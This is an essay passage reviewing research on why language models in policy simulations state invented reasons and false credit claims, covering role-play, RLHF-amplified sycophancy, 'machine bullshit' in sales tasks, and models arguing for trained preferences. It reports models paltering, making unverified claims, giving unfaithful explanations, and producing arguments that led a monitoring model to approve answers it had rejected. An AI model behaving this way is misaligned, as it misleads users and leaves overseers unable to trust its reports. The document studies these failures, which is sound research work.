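These experiments hardly resemble governing, since the models chose among numbers, foods and pairs of answers. Such choices offer few reasons, so it is not surprising that the models made some up. A model that sets a tax has a briefing full of considerations, and the best-fitting reasons it cites may often be the ones that produced its decision.

This objection is serious because Shkolnikov's models did repeat the reason for their choice when the prompt contained one, and there is separate evidence that models' explanations help predict their behaviour. But a full briefing also gives a model more material from which to construct a wrong reason. Zeng and colleagues' GPT-4 had a clear goal and a table of figures when it produced its sustainability argument.

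*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) comes closer to repeated decisions with consequences. A language model (Claude Opus 4.5 in the printed examples) had ten rounds to try to make a computer program run faster by changing the settings of the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. In each round, it looked at hardware measurements, stated a hypothesis about what was slowing the program down, and chose a change.

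The changes helped 72 percent of the time, but the measurements supported the stated cause only 41 percent of the time. In one series, the model's explanation was that its changes would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program became at most 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 percent, so something else must have caused the speedup.

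In a second task, the model adjusted the settings for training a neural network, and the pattern reversed. Its explanations held 90 percent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 percent. Chacón Sartori argues that the causes were visible here, in figures that showed directly whether training was going well. They were mostly hidden in the compiler task, so the model fell back on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work even when the reason given for them is wrong.

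The study is small, the two tasks differ in other ways, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 points. The explanations were about the compiler and the network, not the model's own motives, so they are better evidence about credit claims than about reasons for acting. For credit claims, though, the results fit the contrast between GPT-4's errors about its meat tax and the correct accounts of accidents in Payne's games.

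Payne's accident rule is nearly a choice-swap test, except that the program tells the model about the swap. If the games were run again without that notice, a model that had ordered a limited strike would find a larger one recorded under its name on the next turn. Its private rationale would show whether it disowned the larger strike or explained why it had been necessary.

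## The view that the model speaks as a politician would

A researcher who asks a model to play a finance minister should expect it to talk like one. Politicians defend what they did and take credit for good news, whether or not they caused it. Few real ministers would say "The oil price fell, and my tax cut had little to do with the recovery," even if it were true. On this view, many invented reasons and credit claims are not failures, because the model is playing the role it was given.

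Like the view that models compose their reasons after the fact, this one accepts that a stated reason may have played no part in producing the action. The after-the-fact view treats that reason as a bad report of why the model acted, while this view treats it as a line written for a character, which is no more a report about the model than a speech in a play is a report about the playwright.

### How a model plays a character

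Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that models behave this way because they are trained to continue text. If the text begins by describing a person, the most likely continuation is what such a person would say. The model therefore plays the part, drawing on the novels, interviews and news reports in its training text. For a head of government, that text presumably includes many speeches that claim credit.

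The model does not settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a performer in improvised theatre, because the prompt leaves many characters possible and each new line rules some of them out. In symbols, the probability of a credit claim is roughly

P(claim | prompt) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(claim | character, prompt),

where the sum runs over all the characters that fit the prompt so far. A prompt that describes a president facing re-election gives more weight to characters who boast, and one that describes a statistician gives more weight to characters who don't. The formula describes the model's output. It doesn't imply that the network contains a list of characters, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on that.

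They think it makes little sense to speak of a model's own beliefs or intentions, so they treat its false statements as part of a performance. The model may be playing an honest character but have the wrong information, or it may be playing a deceptive one. It may also be making something up, which they consider natural for a model that has had no further training.

Their account is about base models, and they say it is unclear how well the idea of role-play applies after the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Nearly all the models used in policy simulations have had such training.

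### Credit and blame in real politics

If models play politicians well, they should say the kinds of things real politicians say. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew listed three things that members of the US Congress constantly do to win re-election: advertise themselves, claim credit, and take positions. He defined credit claiming as acting to make others believe that one is "personally responsible" for something desirable the government did. The definition concerns what the audience believes, so it covers both true and false claims.

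R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore hand difficult decisions to someone else, or find a scapegoat when things go wrong.

Grimmer, Westwood and Messing (2013), in *The Impression of Influence*, measured how often legislators claim credit. They collected all 169,779 press releases that members of the US House of Representatives issued from 2005 to 2010, labelled a sample by hand, and trained a program to label the rest. Legislators claimed credit for government spending in about 20.3 percent of the releases.

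Many of these claims are implied. In one press release, Representative Frank LoBiondo "announced" that a volunteer fire company would receive $108,063 from a federal grant programme. He didn't say there that he had obtained the money, and he may have had little to do with it, but a quick reader will probably assume that he obtained it.

Individual legislators varied widely around the average. In 2008, Dan Burton, whose opponent was attacking him for voting for too much spending, claimed credit in 0.5 percent of his press releases. Hal Rogers, who sat on the committee that allocates spending and represented one of the poorest districts in the country, did so in 80.7 percent of his. Republicans as a group claimed credit less often after Barack Obama's election, when their own activists turned against government spending. Their rate fell by 13.1 percentage points between 2005 and 2010, to 9.3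 percent.

The rate also depends on the medium. In *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) studied social media posts and email newsletters by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. Members claimed credit for local funding and projects in only 1.8 percent of these messages, and for work on policy in 10.9 percent.

They also found that these claims have some basis in members' records. Members who got more of their own bills through Congress claimed credit more often, and the same member claimed more credit in more productive sessions. One possible reason is that journalists, interest groups and colleagues can expose a false claim. A simulated politician usually faces no such risk, so even a model that learned to boast from real politicians may lack the fear of exposure that keeps their boasts partly honest.

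### What the view predicts

A defender of the role-play view could excuse any false claim by calling it "in character", so the view needs predictions that could fail. For example, suppose two copies of a model receive the same economic figures and the same list of past decisions. The prompt tells one copy that it is the president, and the other that it is an analyst or a controller whose only job is to keep a quantity at its target. If the view is right, the copy playing the president should claim more credit.

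If this view is right, the president should also claim credit the way real politicians do, often by implying it, and should blame others for bad outcomes. Matching politicians' average rate of credit claiming would be weak evidence, since almost any rate between 0.5 and 80.7 percent matches some member of Congress. A better test would be to change the voters the character answers to and see whether the number of credit claims changes as it did for the Republicans.

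The GPT-4 agent that set a meat tax in Zeng and colleagues' study fits these predictions badly. It played a policymaker's assistant, not a politician, yet it overstated its influence and took the blame for bad outcomes. This is only weak evidence against the view, because the agent was prompted to assess its past policies and the study had no comparison version in which it played a politician.

### The same facts under different roles

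Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, varied the role but not the source material. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B, summarize 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court as a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or a lawyer for one side of a private dispute, or with no role. Summaries written as a lawyer for one side included fewer of the relevant facts than summaries written as a judge or with no role.

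Another model scored o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with an expert's summary. The summaries o1 wrote as a judge averaged about 6.5. Those it wrote as the prosecutor scored 0.15 points higher, and those it wrote as the other lawyers scored about half a point higher. The differences are small, and the measure probably picks up a lot besides partisanship, since even the impartial judge's summaries scored that high.

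Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference in a sample of ten cases, five of them criminal. They judged that all of o1's defence summaries, but fewer than 20 percent of its prosecution summaries, were favourable to the defence.

However, the prompts included instructions as well as job titles. The defence lawyer was instructed to summarize arguments that supported the client and rebut the other side, and the prosecutor was instructed to consider evidence both for and against the accused. The prosecutor's low bias score may therefore reflect this instruction. Likewise, if a model playing a president is instructed to protect his reputation, a boast may come from that instruction and not from the model's idea of a president.

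Giving a model a political leaning also affects which messages it endorses. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models playing a neutral social media user with models playing a left-leaning or right-leaning one. The neutral users generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. The partisan users' endorsements were more polarized, especially for those messages.

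In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when models aren't given a role. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants. They used language models to repeat four political experiments that originally involved 8,558 people. In one of the original experiments, people who expected to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position on an energy law.

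Ten models without a persona did not reproduce the human results. No model's answers correlated strongly and positively with people's in any of the four experiments, though many comparisons were impossible because the models declined to answer too often. This fits the role-play view, since a model without a persona has no party to defend.

Whether adding a persona fixes this is less clear. Pate and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dash and colleagues as evidence that giving models traits such as a political affiliation biases them in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. But when Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles in one of their four experiments, the results still supported their main conclusion.

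These experiments suggest that a role affects which facts a model selects and which messages it endorses. They did not measure what a model claims to have caused. Measuring that would require giving a model the same simulation log in the roles of president and analyst, then counting the credit claims it makes in each.

### Whether models argue as politicians do

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, compared models' replies to personal attacks with those of real politicians. They took 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character, and had five models write the reply. Each model replied once as a generic debater and once as the actual candidate, with background from Wikipedia.

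They sorted the replies into three kinds. A rebuttal disputes the accusation, an undercutter denies that it matters to the argument, and a counterattack targets the opponent's character.

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models as the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

Playing the candidate made the models use undercutters about as rarely as real candidates do, but it hardly increased their counterattacks and moved their use of rebuttals further from that of real candidates. The differences from real candidates in each row add up to 34 percentage points both with and without the persona, so on this measure, telling a model which politician to play did not make it argue more like one overall.

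The choice of model mattered more. As the candidate, Gemini 3.0 Pro counterattacked 26 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 mini only 2 percent. Gajewska and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages attacks on people, but they did not compare models with and without it. If they are right, a model's training as an assistant affects how it plays the character, a complication that Shanahan and colleagues left open. Real politicians often answer blame by blaming someone else, so a model that avoids this may accept blame that a real minister would reject.

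*LLMs as Strategic Actors* compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises run with the New Lines Institute, a think tank. The exercises covered the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan and a wildfire in the United States. The models chose the same actions as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

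GPT-4o sorted the models' justifications by their main argument. Between 34 and 38 percent appealed to stability and de-escalation, 17 to 21 percent to economic interests, and 12 to 16 percent to cooperation with allies and institutions. The researchers conclude that all six models justify their actions in a cooperative tone, with little adversarial reasoning.

That conclusion is less certain than it seems. The instructions to GPT-4o put deterrence, signals to adversaries and the balance of power in the same category as de-escalation, so a threat meant to frighten a rival is counted with a proposal for talks. The paper's list of categories also places this one under "strategic" rather than "cooperative" reasoning. The largest category may therefore include some adversarial reasoning.

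The study also can't show that people would have argued differently. Its abstract mentions a comparison between models and humans in how they frame their arguments, but the paper reports the framing categories only for the models. The human comparison covers the actions and their severity.

Even if the tone is as cooperative as the researchers think, the role assigned in the prompt could explain it. The model has to act as an experienced intelligence analyst at a think tank and make the decisions for every government in the exercise. Measured language suits an analyst, so we would expect it on the role-play view. But to be evidence for that view, the study would need a version in which the model leads one government, as each group of students did. The models also had to write both rounds in a single reply, so they had no first-round results to take credit for.

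Models' justifications can also be compared with official documents. Romanian law proposals come with a statement of motives, which gives the official case for the change. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six models the changes in 15 proposals and asked them to act as experts on Romanian legislation and write the most likely statement for each. Another model then scored each statement from 1 to 5 for how close it came to the real one.

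Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged just over 4.6, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4. These scores are probably too high, because the judge never gave less than 3 and longer answers tended to score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually found the right kinds of argument but supported some of them with made-up article numbers and wrong dates.

The models scored highest, averaging 4.53, on proposals that put European Union directives into national law or changed procedures. They scored lowest, averaging 3.93, on politically unusual proposals, such as one to reserve money for a particular religious institution. Lucau and Voicu conclude that for such proposals the models give plausible reasons based on general templates instead of the actual political motives.

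This partly supports the role-play view, because the models can write the kind of justification that legislators publish. But official statements are written for the public, and the sponsors of the religious proposal may have left out some of their motives. Whether a model's justification matches the statement therefore doesn't reliably show whether it gave the true reason. The models were also explaining other people's proposals rather than their own decisions.

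### In character and still wrong

Even if a model imitates a politician perfectly, a researcher can't assume its claims are true. A simulated finance minister might say "My tax cut ended the recession", just as a real one would, when a fall in the oil price ended the recession in the simulated economy. LoBiondo's announcement was normal for a member of Congress, but that doesn't show who obtained the fire company's grant.

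How much this matters depends on what the simulation is for. A researcher studying political speech may want the minister to boast, but one studying the effects of a tax cut needs to know what actually caused the result, and can't learn that from a speech that would have sounded the same whether or not the tax cut was responsible.

A single text doesn't show whether the boast is a performance or a mistake. The model may have correctly identified the oil price as the cause and written the minister's boast to impress voters. Or it may have misread the figures, in which case its next decision could rest on the same mistake. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* records one explanation for each action and doesn't indicate whether it is a public statement or a private assessment.

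Payne's nuclear crisis games record the models' private passages separately from their public statements. In the private passages, the models called accidental escalations accidents. Without those passages, a reader could have mistaken the escalations for deliberate decisions.

A model can play a politician's private thoughts as well as his speeches, so a private field does not directly show how the model reached its decision. A vain president might write the same boast in his diary. Shanahan and colleagues suggest two further checks. The first is to generate the answer many times from the same prompt. If the model is making things up, its answers should vary widely in meaning, whereas a model playing an honest character with wrong information should give much the same answer each time.

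A deceptive character may also be consistent, so the second check is to change the audience. In their example, a dishonest car dealer faces one buyer who knows only the car's mileage and another who knows only its age. He has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so anyone who plays both buyers can catch him. A researcher could ask the simulated minister to explain the recovery to voters, to the cabinet and to an auditor who already has the oil price figures. If the minister claims credit only to the voters, the claim is probably a performance. If he tells the cabinet the same thing, the model may well have the cause wrong.

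The first check is less reliable for the models that simulations use, since Shanahan and colleagues had base models in mind. The chat model that G. and Lindsey tested varied its answers much less than the base version. A commercial model might likewise invent the same reason every time, and a researcher using the check would mistake the invention for an honest error.

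## The view that training rewards convincing justification

The role-play view does not easily explain why GPT-4 overstated the effect of its meat tax when it was playing an assistant rather than a politician. Another explanation is that models learn the habit in training. Developers reward answers that people like, and people like a confident reason. If this is right, a model will invent reasons in any role, whether it plays a minister or a shop assistant.

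### How feedback strengthens a habit

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People pick the better of two answers, many times over. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

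Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a bad habit more common. They were interested in sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the argument applies to any habit. In an idealized version of the training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

P(answer | prompt) × e^(β × reward),

where P is the probability before training and β measures how strongly the training favours reward. A habit becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than the answers that don't.

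Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers about the economy claim credit, and training doubles the weight of those answers because raters like them. Their share rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or one third. If the weight quadruples, the share rises to half. But if the model had no chance of claiming credit before training, the share would stay at zero, because the training only reweights answers the model might already have written.

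An invented reason can earn a high score because raters see the model's text but not the process that produced it. A rater who has read the briefing can spot a wrong unemployment figure, but not a false motive for a tax cut or a false claim that the cut ended a recession. A false reason scores as well as a true one that sounds equally good, and probably better than an honest "I don't know why I chose this".

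### When admitting the real reason costs reward

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested this mechanism on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They gave it maths problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, but told it not to use the solutions. The reward model scored correct answers highly if the explanation didn't mention the solutions, and lower if it did.

In a second task, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about someone's profession and had to avoid stereotypes. Ferreira and colleagues called an explanation unfaithful if it didn't mention the forbidden cue and the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when that cue was in the prompt. After training on one reward model's preferences, the share of unfaithful explanations in the pronoun task rose from 13.7 to 20.8 percent. With a different reward model, it fell slightly, to 13.2 percent.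 Across both tasks, both reward models and two ways of drawing answers, the share rose in six of eight comparisons.

Where the remedy worked, it is better evidence for the mechanism than the increase itself, because it changed only the information given to the reward model. The researchers reran each prompt without the cue, and if the answer changed, they added a sentence to the reward model's input stating that the language model had relied on the cue. In the pronoun task, training with this extra information reduced the share of unfaithful responses to between 10.7 and 12.3 percent, below its starting level. It helped less with the maths problems.

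The prompt had forbidden using the cue, so admitting its use meant admitting to breaking a rule. Role prompts can create similar pressure. A model told to act in the national interest would probably lose reward for writing that it chose sanctions because they were listed first.

### Measuring disregard for truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects of feedback training. The paper takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

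Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe. For each statement, y is 1 if the model claims it is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The belief p is the probability that the model gives the statement when a separate multiple-choice question asks about it. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. This makes r the ordinary correlation between belief and claim. It is near 1 for an honest model and near −1 for one that systematically lies, so both have an index near 0. An index near 1 means the model's claims are almost uncorrelated with its beliefs.

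A sincerely mistaken model also scores low. When a simulated minister says the tax cut ended the recession, the index could therefore in principle show whether the model wrongly believes this or would make the claim regardless of what it believes.

In the main experiment, small Llama models played shop assistants. A customer asked for a feature, such as an 8K screen, and only the assistant could see which products had it. The group had trained these models for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), using a larger language model in place of human raters. The larger model played a customer who compared conversations with two shops and picked the more satisfying one before finding out whether the product was suitable.

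After this training, Llama-3-8b claimed more often that the cheapest product had the feature. It did so in 67.9 percent of cases where its information contradicted this, up from 11.8 percent, and in 84.5 percent of cases where its information didn't mention the feature, up from 20.9 percent. The index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them.

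They also had another model look for four kinds of misleading language. A finance minister might use them like this:

- **Empty rhetoric** sounds persuasive but has no content: "Our bold reforms have put the nation on the road to renewal."
- **Paltering** misleads with true statements: "Growth has risen every quarter since my tax cut," from a minister who leaves out that it was rising before.
- **Weasel words** avoid commitment: "Many experts believe the cut may have helped."
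- **Unverified claims** are confident statements without evidence: "The tax cut created 40,000 jobs."

All four became more common in the shop. Paltering rose by 57.8 percent and unverified claims by 55.6 percent (the paper reports percentages, but these and the increases below seem to be percentage points). Paltering also did more damage after training, lowering the value of the customer's choice by 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.49 before.

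Liang and colleagues then gave several commercial and open models a wider set of advice and sales tasks. Prompting the models to write a chain of thought before answering consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering. For GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 percent and paltering by 11.5 percent. Most models used fewer weasel words, while unverified claims rose for some and fell for others. Asking a model playing a minister to reason before speaking may therefore make its justification more elaborate without making it more truthful.

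All four kinds also increased when the prompt told the assistant to serve both the user and a company with its own interests. A politician has similarly divided loyalties, to voters and to a party. But the prompt changed and the training didn't, so the result supports the role-play view at least as well.

The paper also reports an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. It is doubtful that the models' claims were almost unrelated to their beliefs, as these values would mean. The test checked whether a model disclosed a product's flaw, and used only cases where the prompt stated that flaw. If a model believed the product had the flaw nearly every time, its beliefs hardly varied, and the correlation between its beliefs and claims would be unreliable however honest the model was.

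### Political prompts

Liang and colleagues also used political questions, which are closer to policy simulations. Llama-3-8b, trained only to satisfy shoppers, wrote more misleadingly about politics too. Weasel words rose by about 9.8 percent, empty rhetoric by 6.1 percent, and paltering and unverified claims by about 4 percent each. These increases are much smaller than those in the shopping task, but they are the best evidence here that the effect of this training extends to other roles.

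Among five larger models, weasel words were the most common kind. On questions of political opinion, they appeared in 36 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers and 83 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. However, the instructions to the judging model listed "some", "many", "might" and "could" as typical weasel words, and on a contested question, "some economists think this could raise prices" may be accurate. When people labelled a sample of answers from the advice and sales tasks, their agreement was 0.03 for weasel words and no higher than 0.18 for the other kinds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

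Adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to the prompt made empty rhetoric, paltering and unverified claims more common. The share of Llama-3.3-70b's answers with empty rhetoric rose from 4 to 36 percent, and the share with paltering rose from 0 to 19 percent. Empty rhetoric rose from 9 to 32 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet paltered and made unverified claims much more often.

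A policy simulation nearly always gives the model a viewpoint, so the model's justifications there are likely to be worse than its answers to neutral questions. But the models were the same with and without the viewpoint, so although training may have made them ready to argue for any side, the prompt triggered this behavior.

### Arguing for a trained preference

Training can also give a model a preference that it then defends when its instructions conflict with it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained copies of Llama 3 8B to reason before answering and rewarded each copy for one kind of behaviour. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests. Each of the others learned to recommend either the safe option, the risky option, a smaller payoff now, or a larger payoff later.

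Howe and Carroll waited until after the training to give each copy written principles that required the opposite. The longer the models had been trained, the less they followed the principles and the more they argued that their answers were consistent with them. One model told to favour long-term benefit recommended the immediate payoff and played down the larger one, saying "I may not even need it in a year". Another justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism.

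Models trained to prefer safe options and models trained to prefer risky ones both defended their preference under principles that required the opposite. Their arguments therefore followed the reward rather than the merits of the options. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, because the model may have reached its answer through the biased argument it wrote down. The explanation would then be faithful but still a poor guide to whether the model followed its instructions. In some cases, the argument led a small monitoring model to approve an answer that it had correctly rejected when shown the answer alone.

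This could affect simulations, because developers train models to avoid harm and role prompts may demand ruthlessness. GPT-5.2 may have had a trained preference for avoiding harm, since it kept choosing restraint in Payne's nuclear games. But it wrote that restraint was failing instead of claiming that it was winning, so it fits the pattern only partly.

In their small experiment, Howe and Carroll ran each training once, on one 8-billion-parameter model, and the rewards always conflicted with the principles the model was later given. Their main prompt also asked most of the models what they thought the right answer was before they went through the principles, which encourages them to defend their first answer. When a stricter prompt simply told the models to follow the principles, they complied more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased. A larger model scored the reasoning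 on a five-point scale, and its scores were within one point of a human rater's in 46 of 50 cases.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

A model can also learn to justify even when no rater prefers convincing reasons. Developers often have good answers to questions but no record of the reasoning behind them, so they show a model each question and its answer and have it write the missing steps. They then train another model on the result. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this practice in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*.

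The first model writes from P(reasoning | question, answer), but the trained model will have to reason from P(reasoning | question). Peng and colleagues measure the influence of the known answer in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning. Trajectory anchoring is the average, over all the tokens in the reasoning, of

H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far),

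where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A high value means that seeing the answer guided the writing at every step. Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in words but increased trajectory anchoring, so the reasoning looked more independent of the answer while depending on it more. Peng and colleagues compare this to trying not to think of a white bear, since the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

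Their remedy has the model first outline the steps, such as "plan", "infer" and "evaluate", without specific results, and then write the reasoning from that outline.

| Instruction to the model | Lexical anchoring | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring | Maths score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 35.0 |
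| Hide the answer, with stronger warnings | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 40.0 |

The last column shows how Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. It scored 70.0 before training on any of this reasoning, and 44.2 with a version of the outline method that used a specially trained teacher model.

Part of the drop is unrelated to backward reasoning, because the training material contained little competition mathematics and every version did worse. The differences between the rows are better evidence, and they suggest that a model trained on justifications learns a confident, direct style that fails when it doesn't know the answer in advance. Peng and colleagues did not test whether such a model also invents more reasons for its own choices.

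### What comparisons before and after training can show

Comparing a model before and after training isolates the effect of that training, whereas different models differ in many ways at once. If Llama-3-8b makes six times as many false claims after a round of feedback, the feedback caused the increase. But this result applies only to that kind of feedback, and other kinds have reduced false claims.

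In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained a second set of models on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then tried one version or the other. At first they were about equally satisfied, rating the model trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the model trained on later ratings 3.69. Once they knew whether the product met their needs, they rated the first model 2.65 and the second 3.71. Credit claims resemble these sales promises because a rater who reads a minister's boast about the economy seldom learns how it would have done without the minister.

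Developers can also reduce such habits by changing the training. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, which share a base model but differ in later training. Sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3. *TruthRL* (2025) rewarded small models for truthfulness and found that they made up far fewer answers to questions they couldn't answer.

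These results count against the strongest form of the view. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in training pushes a model towards the truth. But Ferreira and colleagues' reward model did prefer correct answers to wrong ones, although it had no information about how the model had reached them.

The history of the best-known study in this area supports the same distinction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that training on human feedback made wrong answers more convincing to people without making the models more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that, in the reading-comprehension task, the program had cut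 the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions could not be answered from the text the model received. The reward model did not receive the stories.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text of the story and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They repeated only one of the experiments, without its human raters, and they accept that feedback can in principle teach models to mislead. Their result suggests that training rewards accuracy when the rater can check it. A rater judging a model's account of its own motives never has an equivalent text to check it against.

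None of these experiments involved a simulated government, and none counted credit claims. The view also doesn't clearly predict boasting, because raters may prefer modesty. GPT-4's readiness to blame itself for the meat surplus could be a trained habit too. A simple test would be to write pairs of ministerial statements that differ only in whether they claim credit, and see which ones reward models score higher. If Shapira and colleagues are right, training on those rewards should push a model toward the kind of statement that scores higher.

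Even a clear preference among raters for convincing reasons would not explain where the reasons come from, since feedback amplifies what a model might already write. The "before" models in Ferreira and colleagues' study had already had assistant training, so they can't show what a pure text predictor does. But base models learn from human writing, and much political writing justifies decisions already made, as when a press release is drafted after the minister has decided. A base model that continues the words "The minister said she had cut the tax because" will supply a reason, although no rater has rewarded it for one.

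## The view that stated reasons help make the decision

The fourth view holds that stating reasons often helps a language model make its decision, just as a minister may change her mind while writing out the arguments for and against a tax cut. The three earlier views treat a stated reason as something a model adds to a decision. If the fourth view is right, dismissing a model's reasons means ignoring good evidence.

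On this view, a model's stated reasons are informative, so reading them helps predict what the model would do in other circumstances. The view also holds that writing the reasons helps produce the decision, so the model would sometimes decide differently if it didn't write them. A reason can be informative without having helped produce the decision. For example, a minister who always sides with the car industry could explain her vote accurately long after casting it.

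### Predicting a model from its explanations

If a model playing a finance minister says it cut the fuel tax because unemployment was high, a reader should expect no cut when unemployment is low. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave, and each model explained its answer.

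The researchers then picked a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in no more than two features, such as the patient's age. Another model predicted how the first would answer it, once knowing only the first model's original answer and once after also reading the explanation. They used five predictor models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Their measure is

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

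where A is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. The bottom line is the room for improvement, so a gain of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect and 0 means they didn't help. A negative gain means they made prediction worse. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5 to 82.05 percent, which gives 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35 percent.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | Badly misleading explanations |
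|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, up to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. About 15 percent of the smallest models' explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with about 7 percent for the leading commercial models (last column).

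The predictors too often predicted that the answer would change, and some of the gain came from correcting this bias. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and in 18.2 percent with the explanation. The two strongest predictors had less of this bias, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A researcher who already knows a model well may therefore learn less from its explanations than the table suggests.

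### What an outsider could have guessed

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether models explain themselves better than an onlooker could. Nisbett and Wilson had doubted that people do. The test replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a larger gain in all five families, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 percent with the model's own explanations and 31.7 percent with those from a different family.

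So about nine-tenths of the benefit came from things an outsider could have written, and that share is no evidence that a model can observe its own decisions. The explanations can still be correct, since two models may judge heart disease by the same criteria and both describe them accurately. The small remainder is better evidence, and it appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write hidden reasoning that they could consult.

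The gain also depended heavily on the subject. It averaged 42.8 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations of the dilemmas made prediction worse, with a gain of −30.4 percent.

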